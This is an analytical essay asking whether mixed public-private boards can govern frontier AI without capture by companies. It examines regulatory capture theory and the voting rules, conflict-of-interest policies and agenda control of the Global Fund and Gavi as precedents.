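# Can mixed public and private boards govern frontier AI without being captured?

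## What a mixed board is and how to recognise capture

A mixed board is a governing board with seats for at least two of three groups: companies, governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The best-known examples govern the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries. Several authors have proposed similar bodies for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the companies that build them. The main worry about such boards is capture, in which the companies with seats gradually turn the body towards their own interests and away from its public purpose.

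### Seats, votes and staff

An organisation's board sets its strategy, approves its budget and appoints its chief executive, usually in a handful of meetings a year. Between meetings, a secretariat of permanent staff prepares the board's papers and carries out its decisions.

A board seat lets its holder attend, read the papers and speak, but it does not always include a vote. The power of a vote depends on the voting rule. If a board of eighteen decides by a two-thirds majority, a motion needs twelve votes, so the blocking minority, the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision, is seven. A single company member on that board can do little more than speak, whereas three who vote together need only four allies to block a motion.

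No board has room for every drug maker or charity with a stake in its work, so similar bodies often form a constituency, which shares one seat and chooses who fills it. *Civil society participation in global public private partnerships for health* gives a figure of 472 organisations for the NGO constituency of a single partnership on maternal and child health. Most partnerships in that study instead recruited their civil society members as individuals, with vague selection criteria or none. Members recruited this way don't answer to a constituency that can withdraw them if they ignore it. Some boards also have independent members, who represent no constituency and have no professional tie to the board's work.

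Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can find out what happened and impose a consequence. Company managers are accountable to shareholders, and ministries are accountable, eventually, to voters, so members of a shared board answer to different people. In *Global public–private partnerships*, a 2000 review of such arrangements in health, Buse and Walt found no sign that anyone had worked out sanctions for a negligent partner. The expert committee for the drug company Merck's programme to donate a river blindness treatment reported to Merck itself.

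### Why health agencies turned to mixed boards, and why AI revives the idea

In the 1990s companies did little research on drugs and vaccines for the diseases of poor countries because they expected too small a return. Public agencies could not fill the gap alone. According to Buse and Walt, the World Health Organization (WHO) had $29 million for controlling tropical diseases in 1998 and 1999, while the Gates Foundation committed $100 million to one vaccine programme in the first half of 1999 alone. *Public – private 'partnerships' in health* (Nishtar 2004) traces public–private partnerships to this shortage of resources and to weak public management. Governments tried subsidies that lowered the cost of research and promises that enlarged the eventual market. *Public–private partnerships for health* (Widdus) calls these "push" and "pull" interventions. Partnerships multiplied quickly, and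 *Public–private health partnerships*, which sets out a strategy for WHO, cites a count of nearly 70.

None of this required a company on a governing board, since an agency can buy a drug, subsidise research or accept a donation under an ordinary contract. Gómez and Atun (2013), in *Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance*, explain the form of the boards by who helped found each body. States alone founded the World Bank, and only states sit on its board, with votes in proportion to their shares. NGOs, foundations and companies helped to create the Global Fund and Gavi, and the rules of both bodies reflect that coalition. Gómez and Atun also judge the two newer bodies more open and more responsive than the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank. That finding deserves some caution, since they compared only four bodies, picked them partly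 because they already expected the outcomes to differ, and had worked inside some of them. They also attribute the difference mainly to the presence of civil society, so their study provides little evidence of what company seats add.

Frontier AI has a similar but wider gap between public responsibility and private capacity. Industry developed nearly 90 per cent of the most notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, and few firms have the capital and computing power to build frontier systems. In the words of NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes." A government that wants to know what a new model can do has to ask the company that trained it, or get access from that company to run its own tests. This gap may help explain why *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho,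 Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used Gavi and the Global Fund as precedents when outlining a partnership to spread access to advanced AI.

The parallel with vaccines is limited. Vaccine makers had a product that public bodies wanted to buy, whereas a safety board for frontier AI might have to tell its own members to stop doing something profitable.

### What capture means

The modern literature on capture starts with the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the idea is still associated with him.

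Stigler's best example is the American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about 5 billion dollars a year in higher prices. He reckoned that the industry would have been just as happy with 2.5 billion in cash, but it did not ask for a subsidy because every new refinery could have claimed a share, whereas the quotas protected existing firms. He argued more generally that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new rivals. This matters for a safety board because a large AI company that argues for a demanding and expensive test may be right about the danger, but its smaller competitors may be unable to afford the test.

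Capture can also make rules weaker. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this "corrosive" capture and think most recent complaints are about it. So a rule's strictness alone doesn't show whether companies distorted it. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree, whereas Stigler treated it as all-or-nothing. Under weak capture, companies reduce the public benefit of regulation, but the public still does better than it would with no regulation, so a weakly captured board may be worth repairing. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or with a completely new regulator.

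Their definition concerns regulators, but some mixed boards don't regulate anyone. A board is captured when its decisions consistently, and not just in one bad vote, favour the interests of those it should govern or buy from at the expense of its public purpose.

### How companies can come to steer a board

Voting is the visible route to capture. Companies rarely need a majority, because a firm that favours the status quo only needs a blocking minority to stop new rules. Seat counts are therefore better evidence of a company's power to block decisions than of its power to get the decisions it wants.

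A company that pays for a board's secretariat gives the staff a reason to keep that company happy. Company representatives may also help decide how to spend other people's money. The Medicines for Malaria Venture, a partnership for developing new drugs, aimed to raise up to 30 million dollars a year, mostly from public sources. Buse and Walt calculated that over ten years a governing structure with corporate members might control 300 million dollars of public funds, while the companies contributed as they saw fit. Companies can also use threats. An official who wants to serve the public may still back down when a company hints at a lawsuit or political retaliation, and on a voluntary board a company can threaten to leave and withdraw its money or data.

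If a board relies on figures from companies, and its secretariat has no means of checking them, the companies have shaped the board's decision before members discuss it. Part-time members are badly placed to challenge them. People interviewed for *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* described large, unwieldy boards whose members were at a disadvantage because they served short terms.

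Capture through jobs or a shared outlook is harder to see. An official who hopes for a post in the industry may go easy on it, and one who works closely with its people for years may come to think as they do without noticing. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's volume, calls the second process "cultural capture". The lawyer Richard Olney expressed a similar idea in 1892, when he advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission. The older such a commission grew, he wrote, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what Olney expected.

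The last route to capture is agenda-setting, which means deciding which questions and options reach the board, and in what form. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power has a second face, because besides winning open disputes, the powerful can prevent others by confining decisions to safe subjects. A board's voting record may therefore look spotless because the awkward questions never reached it. This kind of influence is hard to prove. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz confused covert control with an institution's general bias, and that their approach did not help empirical research.

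The objection is fair, but sometimes a missing item leaves evidence. *Lacking Clarity or Strategic Ambiguity?* discusses a United Nations declaration on non-communicable diseases. NGOs, academic institutions and some member states had pressed for rules on conflicts of interest, where people or their employers stand to gain or lose from a decision they help to make. The final text encouraged partnerships across sectors and mentioned the risk of such conflicts only briefly. A researcher can at least show that the rules were requested and left out, though this doesn't establish who removed them.

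### Why influence alone does not prove capture

Companies get seats on mixed boards so that they can influence decisions, which means their influence alone doesn't show capture. Showing that they profited from a decision is not much better evidence, because almost any policy leaves someone better off.

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim of capture. The claimant must define the public interest in terms that could be proved wrong. She must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intentionally acted in a way that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests meeting the first requirement by using the purpose that legislators wrote into law. An international board's nearest equivalent is its charter, though charters can be vague enough to fit almost any policy.

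The test for capture on a mixed board is whether a decision departs from the board's public purpose, benefits the companies, and can be traced to their influence. Tracing influence matters more than it does for a regulator, and intent matters less, because a company's representative is already expected to advance the company's view. Useful evidence would include drafts from before and after company comments, or a difference between how the board votes when company members take part and how it votes when they recuse themselves (leave the discussion or the vote) because of a conflict of interest.

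Each step can fail, as Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. Lobbying is observable, but measuring its influence requires knowing what the regulator would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Benefit is also hard to judge. If lobbying cuts the cost of a rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, the industry is better off than under the first draft but still billions worse off than with no rule. The public may have lost nothing if the first draft cost far more than it was worth. Bad outcomes can also result from laziness, short-sightedness or incompetence.

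Few cases meet this standard. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed in any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the closest any American case comes to a full demonstration of capture, but even there they find proof of the airlines' own action and intent elusive. They accept that such a high standard will miss some real capture. For mixed boards, that risk grows with secrecy. If a board publishes neither minutes nor votes, a lack of evidence against the companies does little to show that they haven't captured it.

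### The case for company seats, and the case against

The strongest argument for seating companies on a board is that they know things nobody else knows. CorpWatch's *UN-Business Partnerships* quotes the view that "only private sector firms can provide the research, technology, and development capacity" for problems in health, the environment and information. For frontier AI this is almost literally true. Engineers inside a company can tell immediately whether a proposed test is feasible, or whether a model could pass it while remaining dangerous. A company that helped to write a rule also has less excuse for ignoring it, which matters because, where no treaty binds anyone, compliance may depend entirely on companies' willingness. Supporters also expect faster decisions because the people who must act are already on the board, but the evidence for this is poor. Several interviewees in *Understanding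 the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* said that balancing so many constituencies had made some of the larger boards slow.

This conflicts with the old rule that nobody should judge their own case. A company that votes on a safety limit is helping to decide how much its own product may earn. It also knows more than the other members, so they cannot easily tell whether its technical advice is honest or self-interested. A seat on the board makes the company look more respectable, too. Buse and Walt listed authority and legitimacy among the benefits companies gained from partnership, and judged the drawbacks for companies small compared with the gains. They feared that public bodies would lose credibility, and that control would shift from the United Nations' governing bodies to steering groups in which companies had a larger say.

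Much of the disagreement is about what a vote adds. Companies can share their knowledge through an advisory committee, a legal duty to disclose, or a non-voting seat, so the need for that knowledge is a reason to hear them but not enough by itself to give them a vote. Commitment is a better argument for a vote, because a company that can only advise may decide not to take part. How much that matters depends on whether the body has other leverage over the company, such as a law or a large purchase order.

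It also matters who holds the industry seat. Trevor Hancock, a critic whom Buse and Walt discuss, wanted global partnerships to deal with industry associations because a single firm may use its place for competitive gain. An association reduces that danger, but it does nothing about the interests that all the firms share, which often include keeping newcomers out.

### Six questions for any board

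The routes of capture suggest six questions. Asking the same questions about every board makes it possible to compare a vaccine buyer with a financial regulator or a body that governs AI.

1. Who sits and votes? It matters how many seats companies hold, and also whether they choose their own representatives.
2. Who prepares the agenda? The answer may be the secretariat, a committee or the chair, and the useful evidence is what people proposed and the board never saw.
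3. Who pays? The secretariat's salaries count here as well as the programmes, and so does any company's freedom to stop paying.
4. Who holds the information? A board that can commission its own tests or audits stands in a different position from one that relies on what companies send it.
5. Who can stop a decision? The voting rule gives the formal blocking minority, but a supplier that can withhold its product may have a veto without any vote.
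6. Who checks the result? Accountability needs someone outside the board, perhaps an auditor, a court or a public supervisor, with access to the records and the power to impose a consequence.

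## The Global Fund: equal votes for donors and implementers

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has worked from Geneva since 2002. It collects money in fundraising rounds called replenishments and grants it to health programmes in poorer countries. By June 2019 it had paid out more than 41.6 billion dollars. The fund has no country offices, so governments, NGOs and other local bodies, which it calls "implementers", run the programmes. Implementers have as many votes on the fund's board as donors do, and companies share a single vote on the donors' side.

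### Ten votes on each side

Of the 28 seats on the Global Fund's *Constituencies* page, 20 carry a vote.

| Group | Votes | Who holds the seats |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 10 | Eight seats for public donors: the United States; the United Kingdom; France; Germany; Japan; Canada, Switzerland and Australia; the European Commission with four European states; and Point Seven, a group that includes Sweden and Denmark. One seat for private foundations and one for companies. |
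| Implementers | 10 | Seven seats for regional groups of countries, one for NGOs from developed countries, one for NGOs from developing countries, and one for communities living with the diseases. |
| Non-voting members | 0 | Eight seats: the chair, the vice-chair, the executive director, the World Health Organization, the World Bank, UNAIDS (the United Nations' AIDS programme), partner organisations, and additional public donors. |

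The board tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote, and the motion needs support from two thirds of the members present in each group. The Inspector General's 2014 *Governance Review* of the fund quotes this rule from the by-laws, and the same threshold applied in 2017.

With everyone present, a two-thirds majority in each group of ten takes seven votes, so four members of either group can block a motion. If all twenty voted in one pool under a two-thirds rule, blocking a motion would take seven. The split therefore makes motions a good deal easier to block. A motion with sixteen votes out of twenty fails if the four opponents are all in the same group.

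To block a decision, the company member needs three allies from the donor group. Even with the foundations' vote, it needs two public donors. The eight public donors can reach the required seven votes without either private seat. Among implementers, the two NGO seats and the communities' seat are one vote short of a block, so they need one regional constituency to join them.

Because the rule counts members present, a member who attends and abstains has the same effect as one who votes against. Absences can make blocking easier. If only eight donors attend, six must agree and three can block, so the company would need only two allies.

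The threat of a block matters more than the vote itself. Board members told the Inspector General in 2014 that minorities frequently threatened to block decisions to pull them towards their own interests. They said this led to negotiations in the corridors and compromises that pleased few people. The Inspector General's office could not confirm this account from other evidence. It also could not check a second complaint, that members approved decisions in committee and then opposed them at the board, because the public records did not show how anyone had voted. For the same reason, outsiders cannot compare votes taken with and without the company member.

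### Who fills the company seat

Sherwin Charles, chief executive of the anti-malaria initiative Goodbye Malaria, holds the company seat at the end of 2026. According to the Global Fund's *Board* page, he helped the restaurant group Nando's become one of the first African corporations to donate to the fund. His alternate, who can serve in his place, is Silas Holland of the American drug company Merck & Co., whose policy work covers HIV treatment and prevention. A firm with a commercial interest in one of the fund's three diseases can therefore fill at least the alternate's post.

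To address this, the constituency's own rules require both people to represent the views of the whole private sector constituency "and not those of their employer", and ultimately to put the fund's interests first. Morrow Sodali's *The Global Fund 2023-24 Governance Performance Assessment* (2024) recommended this wording to the other constituencies. It should discourage a member from lobbying for one firm's product, but not from lobbying for interests that drug makers may share, such as on prices or patents.

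The board's wider rules on conflicts of interest were weak at first. In 2014 the Inspector General wrote that the fund had "many conflicts and little control". Every board member had to file a declaration of interests, but only 42 per cent did so in 2013 and 76 per cent in 2014. The policy covered only professional or personal financial interests. It gave no clear guidance on electronic votes or on decisions that pass unless somebody objects.

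By 2016, 84 per cent of board members were filing declarations, and the Global Fund had appointed an ethics officer. The Inspector General's follow-up, *Governance Review* (2017), still found the definition too narrow. Nobody systematically checked whether declarations were complete, although the General Counsel had come across some that were wrong or had gaps. The weakness over electronic votes also mattered, because the board approved most funding proposals that way.

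Most of the conflicts in these reviews concern people who receive or give grants. One board member wanted to ban the main grant recipients from the board and to have rules for donors "protecting their own money". A supplier's interest in a purchasing decision would count as financial even under the narrow definition. The reviews report no such case, though neither set out to look for one.

The same problem exists inside recipient countries, where a committee called a country coordinating mechanism brings together officials, NGOs, people living with the diseases and often companies. The committee applies for grants, nominates the organisations that will manage them and oversees the work. A member whose own organisation wants a grant can help choose the recipient and later help supervise it. Recusal is the obvious remedy, but it is awkward in a small country where most capable organisations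 already have a seat.

The fund struggled to decide who should oversee these committees. Its board leaders moved the job from the Strategy Committee to the Ethics and Governance Committee in 2016, and people were still disputing the move when the Inspector General reported in April 2017. Some people serve at both levels. The board member for the Eastern Mediterranean has chaired Tunisia's country committee since 2014, and the alternate member for South East Asia chairs the oversight committee of Nepal's country committee.

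### A large board that was slow to oversee risk

After the Inspector General's two reviews, the fund hired outside consultants. *The Global Fund Governance Performance Assessment* (Nestor, Genberg and colleagues, 2021) drew on 80 survey responses and 31 interviews. Morrow Sodali collected 128 responses, conducted 49 interviews and watched a board meeting in person. Both teams averaged the survey answers on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Nearly all the respondents were insiders, so the scores measure satisfaction better than performance.

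Risk management was the board's worst failing in 2014. Reforms in 2011 had made it one of the board's six core duties, yet the board had never looked at the fund's register of risks, which it should have reviewed every year. The framework for managing risk dated from 2009. Since April 2013 the chief risk officer had taken three revised versions to a committee, but none had reached the board. One member told the Global Fund's Inspector General that risk management was "everywhere and nowhere". It was neglected because the board, the three committees and a coordinating group were all responsible for it. Nobody seems to have hidden the subject on purpose.

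By 2017 the board had approved a risk policy and put risk on every agenda. But it had still not defined its risk appetite, meaning how much risk the fund should accept in pursuit of its goals, so it had little basis for holding staff accountable for taking too much or too little. Of the attention the board gave to risk, 57 per cent went to recovering money from past grants, which the Global Fund's Inspector General thought left too little time for threats to the programmes themselves.

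Four years later, the fund had defined its appetite for nine kinds of risk. Nestor and colleagues praised its risk department but still wanted one committee to take formal charge of risk. In the 2023–24 survey, board members rated the definition of risk appetite a comfortable 1.12, but members of the audit and finance committee, who know the subject best, rated it 0.75. The board learned to oversee risk, but taking more than six years to complete a basic step sets a poor precedent for a frontier AI board, whose main business would be risk.

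The reviewers disagreed about whether the board is too big. Each member could bring up to nine delegates, so about 200 people came to a typical meeting. In 2017 the Inspector General listed the board's size among problems unresolved since 2002. A committee on governance reform had found no majority for any alternative, and the board postponed the question until 2019 or 2020. The consultants Morrow Sodali thought 28 members appropriate. Effective company boards usually have seven to nine, but the consultants compared the fund with other bodies that represent many interests. They doubted that the benefit of dropping a few members would outweigh the loss of representation.

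That seems right for a fund that depends on broad support to raise money. A smaller board would also require some members to give up their seats, which helps explain why the question has stayed open for so long.

### Speeches prepared in advance

Board members often read out written statements. Nestor and colleagues advised against this in 2021 because members had already posted the statements online. At the November 2023 meeting that Morrow Sodali observed, the chair and vice-chair told members several times not to read out statements, but many still did. Only a handful of members responded to what another constituency had said.

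The habit comes from how constituencies work. Some contain as many as 35 countries or organisations, which negotiate a common position before the meeting, often across languages and time zones. A representative who improvises may say something the others never agreed to. As one participant pointed out, a constituency can't let its delegate decide on the spot and also insist on prior agreement.

The drawback is that members don't bargain with each other in board meetings. When board members rated whether meetings encouraged open communication, their average score fell from 1.19 in the 2021 assessment to 0.33 in 2024. Members spoke more freely at closed retreats, which improved the discussion but moved it further from public view.

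A related complaint is that board members put their constituencies first. Under the fund's rules, they are supposed to represent their constituencies and also act in the fund's best interests. In the 2023–24 survey, the statement that members act for the fund as a whole scored lowest of all the questions, at 0.07. Board members gave it 0.18, and the secretariat gave it −0.73. Some respondents didn't see favoring a constituency as misconduct, because the board's design encourages it. Nestor and colleagues suggested adding independent voting members, as Gavi has done.

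### Who shapes the agenda

The Coordinating Group, made up of the board's chair and vice-chair and the leaders of its three committees, formally controls the agenda. It consults the secretariat and takes suggestions from constituencies. In practice the secretariat has the most control, because its staff write the board's papers and stay longer than board members do. In December 2020 the average board member had served 1.6 years. Two thirds of the members and alternates who attended the April 2015 meeting had left by November 2016.

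Nestor and colleagues described "stage setting", in which the secretariat gave the people chairing meetings very detailed guidance on how to run them. They thought it a sensible response to high turnover, but it also discouraged the chairs from taking the initiative and fed a suspicion that the staff controlled everything. Some board members reacted by asking for more information, which made the papers longer and harder to use. For the four meetings before the 2017 review, between 63 and 73 per cent of the documents sent to the board were for information only, and the average agenda item got 52 minutes.

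The staff complained that the board interfered in daily management and gave them no clear direction. One person told Morrow Sodali that the board asked for "20 different things from 20 constituencies" without discussing them. For example, the fund costed its current strategy on the assumption that the 2022 replenishment would raise $18 billion, but donors pledged $15.7 billion. The board didn't then say what to drop, so the secretariat gained power because its staff had to interpret a set of parallel statements themselves.

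The board does not always follow the secretariat or its committees. In November 2016 it overturned decisions on performance targets and on wambo.org, the fund's online marketplace for health products, although committees had unanimously backed both. Suppliers of drugs and equipment had a stake in the marketplace, but the Inspector General did not say which members led the opposition.

Large donors have teams to read the papers and draft positions. Many implementers do not, even with the money the fund gives them for this purpose. Nestor and colleagues noticed that donors tended to speak first or early, which left others less time or none. In the transcripts for the 2014 review, implementing countries held seven of the twenty votes (35 per cent) but used only 27 per cent of voting members' speaking time.

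Donors did not have full control, however. In the 2023–24 survey, they were less comfortable than implementers about challenging others in meetings, scoring 0.08 against 0.50. Both groups told Morrow Sodali that they could take part in decisions in a balanced way. Donors' power over who gets a vote is easier to show. Countries that join as "additional public donors" have a seat but no vote, although some give more than countries in voting constituencies. One interviewee complained that key donors, in this case governments, were "capturing" seats.

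NGOs have advantages beyond their three votes. Nestor and colleagues wrote that civil society, like the donors, has more resources to prepare and take part than implementing countries usually do. NGOs also have people who know the institution well. Javier Hourcade Bellocq, the vice-chair since October 2026, previously worked in the communities' constituency on the board. However, none of the four reviews shows that NGOs control which questions reach the board.

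There is least evidence of capture by the companies. No reviewer described them as steering the agenda, and one respondent in 2023–24 complained that the board was "wary of the private sector" and had failed to use what companies could offer. This is only limited evidence against capture, because the reviewers asked whether the board worked well and did not trace particular decisions to particular firms.

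The fund also had some control over its critics. The Inspector General's office has a degree of independence, but it reports to the board through a committee, and the board approves its budget. The office finished the 2017 review in April of that year, then delayed publication at the request of the board's leaders until they completed a plan for responding in May 2018. The leaders did eventually ask for the review's release, but the people under review had influenced when the public could read it.

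### Heineken and influence without a vote

A company can benefit from the Global Fund without using the company seat. In January 2018 the fund announced a partnership with the brewer Heineken, which was to provide expertise in logistics and communication to health programmes in Africa. Public health groups objected. Heavy drinking raises the risk of HIV and tuberculosis and makes it harder for patients to keep up their treatment, so a brewer would gain respectability by helping to fight diseases that its product makes worse.

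At the end of March the fund suspended the partnership after reports that women who promoted Heineken's beer in bars faced sexual exploitation and health risks. The decision therefore did not settle the critics' broader question of whether a health fund should work with alcohol companies at all.

By the standard set out earlier, this was not a proven case of capture. Heineken stood to gain in reputation, and the arrangement conflicted with the fund's purpose, but there is no sign that the company changed how the fund spent its grants or what it told countries about alcohol. A blocking minority does not protect against a company that deals with an organisation directly, and board members' declarations of interest would not reveal the problem if none of them stood to profit. In this case, journalists and health campaigners put pressure on the fund over the arrangement. Any similar body would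 need rules about whose help and money it accepts, as well as who votes.

### Less money, same votes

The fund's finances became much worse after the 2022 shortfall. In 2025 the United States and several European governments cut their foreign aid, and the fund reduced grants it had already promised to countries by about 1.4 billion dollars. At the replenishment summit that November, donors pledged a little over 11 billion dollars against a target of 18 billion.

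None of this changed the formal balance, and in December 2026 donors and implementers still have ten votes each. But the board can only allocate money the fund has received. Four implementers can block a plan for sharing out the cuts, but they cannot make a donor pay. The fund was already vulnerable to donors giving less before the crisis, since the Group of Seven large economies supplied 78 per cent of pledges at the time of the Global Fund's 2017 review. When money is short, a large donor that hints at giving less has more influence than its single vote implies, and the remaining large donors become harder to refuse. This is an inference from the fund's dependence on large donors, since such negotiations leave little public record.

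The cuts also make it more urgent for the board to choose between priorities, which it avoided doing when the gap was much smaller. If it keeps avoiding the choice, the secretariat will have to decide which programmes shrink.

Scarce funding could also change who counts as a donor. At the 2022 replenishment, 22 implementing countries pledged money, and Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa each pledged more than some countries in the donor group. South Korea now supplies the alternate for Japan's seat, while Qatar represents the additional public donors but still has no vote. The fund has a reason to offer such countries more influence in return for larger contributions.

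The Global Fund has a similar reason to look to companies. Interviewees in 2023–24 already saw room for more private money, and the Fund, several billion dollars short, will find an offer like Heineken's harder to turn down. If companies gain influence there in the next few years, it will probably be through contributions and partnerships, because they still have only one vote in the donor group.

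## Gavi: vaccine makers on the board of a vaccine buyer

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, pays for vaccines in poorer countries, and vaccine makers hold two seats on its board. This makes it a harder test of a mixed board than the Global Fund, whose single company member seems to have had little effect. Gavi keeps manufacturers out of most votes that affect their sales, and there is no good evidence that they steer the board through their seats. But they have bargaining power as suppliers, which no voting rule can remove. The long argument over Gavi's best-known deal with them, a $1.5 billion subsidy for pneumococcal vaccine, is mostly about that power.

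Vaccine makers took part in Gavi from the beginning. In March 1998, when childhood immunisation was stalling in the poorest countries, the World Bank brought vaccine company executives together with international agencies, foundations and NGOs. Klabbers (2025), in *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*, recounts how an industry representative asked why companies should spend heavily on an AIDS vaccine when nobody was buying even the existing vaccines for poor countries. Gavi was created in response to that complaint. Manufacturers sat on its board from the first formal meeting in October 1999. *The pharmaceutical industry supports Gavi's high-level pledging meeting* (2025), a statement by the drug makers' international federation, IFPMA, still calls them "founding partners".

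### Two seats among twenty-seven votes

Gavi (2026) lists 28 board seats: 18 for representatives of institutions and constituencies, nine for independent members, and one for the chief executive, who has no vote. The statutes, as amended in June 2018, give five of the 18 representative seats to donor governments and five to the governments of developing countries (Gavi, 2018). WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation have one each, as do civil society and research institutes. Vaccine makers have the last two, one for those from industrialised countries and one for those from developing countries.

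The pharmaceutical federation IFPMA fills the first industry seat. DCVMN, a network of developing-country vaccine manufacturers, fills the second. Its procedures require the representative to be the chief executive or a senior vice-president of a member company (DCVMN, 2014). The post normally rotates every three years. The representative shares board papers with the other member companies unless they are confidential.

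One firm can fill a seat meant to represent a whole industry. Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* (2026), prepared for the July meeting, lists Pfizer executives as both the IFPMA member and the alternate. For developing-country manufacturers, it lists only an alternate, from Bio Farma of Indonesia. Seven months earlier, Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* (2025) listed an IFPMA alternate from Merck and an executive of India's Bharat Biotech in the developing-country seat.

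Gavi's board first seeks consensus. If that fails, a motion needs two thirds of the members present and voting. When all 27 votes are cast, 18 pass a motion and ten block it. The ten governments can therefore block a motion on their own, while the nine independent members need one more vote and the two manufacturers need eight more. On the Global Fund's board, where donors vote as a separate group, the only company member needs just three other votes to block a motion.

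Gavi counts only those who vote, so recusals lower the number of votes needed to pass or block a motion. If five members step aside, the other 22 need 15 votes to pass a motion, and eight can block it. Low attendance has the same effect. At the quorum of 14, five votes would be enough to block a motion, but manufacturers could rarely take advantage of this because they usually have to step aside when their own products are at issue.

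The seat is valuable to a vaccine maker mainly because its holder learns early what a very large customer is planning and can explain how long a new production line would take. Under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), the board's secretary prepares the agenda with the chair and vice-chair, but any member may ask the board to take up something else.

Outsiders can't easily find out how manufacturers use that right, because Gavi's minutes rarely name speakers. In July 2025, one board member urged Gavi to add a broader vaccine against human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer. The chief executive replied that Gavi had a new process for assessing such products. An outsider can't tell whether the suggestion came from a health minister or a company that sells such a vaccine.

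### The 2011 dispute and the lost committee seat

Conflicts of interest were rare in Gavi's early years because the alliance's board, which included vaccine manufacturers, set strategy but did not hold the money. A separate American charity held it, and the members of the charity's board did not represent any organisation. Gavi merged the two boards in 2009, which put manufacturers on the body that approved spending.

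In June 2011, as donors pledged $4.3 billion to Gavi in London, Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) said that the drug companies on the board were skewing its decisions. Mohga Kamal-Yanni, a policy adviser at Oxfam, called the arrangement "far too cosy". At a board meeting that year, manufacturers' delegations had to leave the room before members discussed whether to pay for vaccines against additional diseases.

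The manufacturers thought this was too harsh. Klabbers reports that they argued the board needed to hear about production times, and that other members had an interest too, since donors would have to pay for the new vaccines, countries would receive them, and UN agencies might have extra work. The argument about information was reasonable, and Gavi largely accepted it. In later years the manufacturers could stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote. Their comparison with the other members is weaker, because a government that wants more vaccines for its children is pursuing Gavi's purpose, while a company that wants to sell more may not be.

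When the board met in Dhaka in November 2011, members asked for more time to consider a revised text of its written policy, and they approved it the following June.

In between, the manufacturers gave up a more powerful position, a seat on Gavi's 12-member Executive Committee, which could take urgent decisions between board meetings. The vaccine industry had held the seat since 2008, but in the spring of 2012 both groups of manufacturers decided not to seek reappointment. Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure* (2012) reports that Gavi's chair, Dagfinn Høybråten, called the move voluntary and said it would simplify decisions on commercially sensitive matters.

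That is probably true, but it may be incomplete. Under the rules at the time, members had to leave for both the discussion and the vote on sensitive items related to their constituencies, and much of this committee's work was commercially sensitive. The companies were therefore drawing criticism for a seat they often couldn't use. Public pressure may well have influenced them, although neither they nor Gavi said so.

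Gavi removed the Executive Committee from its statutes in 2017. The Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee takes decisions that could move a market or reveal commercial information, and it is the only standing committee that can decide on the board's behalf (Gavi, *Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee Charter*, 2023). None of the 14 people the board appointed to it from January 2026 represents a manufacturer. Industry representatives do sit on committees that advise the board, including the Governance Committee and the Programme and Policy Committee, which examines vaccine proposals before the board sees them.

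### What a member with a conflict may still do

Gavi's *Conflicts of Interest Policy for Governance Bodies* (2020) covers organisational, personal and financial interests, including those of family members. It applies to apparent conflicts as well as real ones. Members declare their interests when they join, again every January, and whenever something changes. The secretariat keeps a register and gives the board a list at each meeting.

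In July 2026 one independent member declared that a stepdaughter worked at Pfizer's British subsidiary, and another declared a seat on the board of Orion, a Finnish drug company. The lists had incomplete entries for three alternate board members.

Gavi's *Guidance and Procedure Conflicts of Interest Policy for Governance Bodies* sets out the procedure for a decision that would send money to a member's organisation. The chair announces who has an interest, and anyone the chair misses must speak up. Everyone, including the conflicted members, hears the staff's presentation. Each conflicted member may then make one statement, and then stays in the room but keeps silent while the others discuss the matter. The chair can ask conflicted members to leave for the vote. They do not vote, and the secretary notes this in the minutes.

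A member with a business stake in a competing bid must withdraw from both the discussion and the vote. Members whose organisations would help carry out a decision but receive no money yet may join the whole discussion. Representatives of developing countries can vote on nearly everything, except decisions specifically about their own country's programme. In doubtful cases the board's chair usually decides, and a member can appeal to the Governance Committee. The board can remove a member for serious misconduct if three quarters of the remaining members agree, and the constituency then chooses a replacement.

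The minutes that Gavi (2025) published for July, and those that Gavi (2025) published for December, show how this works in practice.

| Decision in 2025 | Vaccine makers | Other members who recused themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on which countries get support and what they pay (July) | Both, on the whole decision | WHO, UNICEF, World Bank, civil society and research institutes, on health-system grants only |
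| Stockpile of mpox vaccine (July) | Both | WHO, UNICEF, civil society |
| Maternal vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus (July) | Both | WHO, UNICEF |
| Funding for partner organisations (July) | Neither | WHO, UNICEF, World Bank, civil society, research institutes |
| Vaccine budgets for each country (December) | Both, on the list of guaranteed vaccines only | WHO, UNICEF, World Bank, civil society, research institutes |

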